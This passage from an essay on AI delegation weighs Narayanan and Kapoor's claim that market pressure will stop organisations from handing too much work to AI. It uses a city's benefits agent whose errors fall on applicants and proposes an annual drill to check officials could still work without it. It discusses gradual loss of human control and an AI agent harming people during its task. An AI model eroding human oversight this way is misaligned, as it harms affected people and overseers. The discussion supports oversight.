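Narayanan and Kapoor accept that organisations will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, and that this would make the work harder to understand and control. But they expect the added danger to discourage organisations from going too far, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, and believe regulation should reinforce this. (They leave military AI out of their analysis.)

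Their reply is convincing where bad control soon leads to expensive errors, as it would in a company that pays the wrong suppliers. It is weaker for the city, where the agent makes few errors and those it does make harm the applicants rather than the city. The market does little to protect the applicants, because they cannot take their business elsewhere.

A sceptic can fairly object that societies have long depended on machines without losing control of them. Few banks could go back to paper ledgers, and hardly anyone wants them to. The argument that people are gradually losing control is also hard to test, because a period without failures is consistent both with that argument and with the view that all is well.

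An organisation can test whether it could stop using the agent by practising without it. Once a year, the city could have its officials decide a week's applications themselves, explain the results to the council, and carry out one policy change. If they can't do this, the city should rebuild those skills before giving the agent any more authority.
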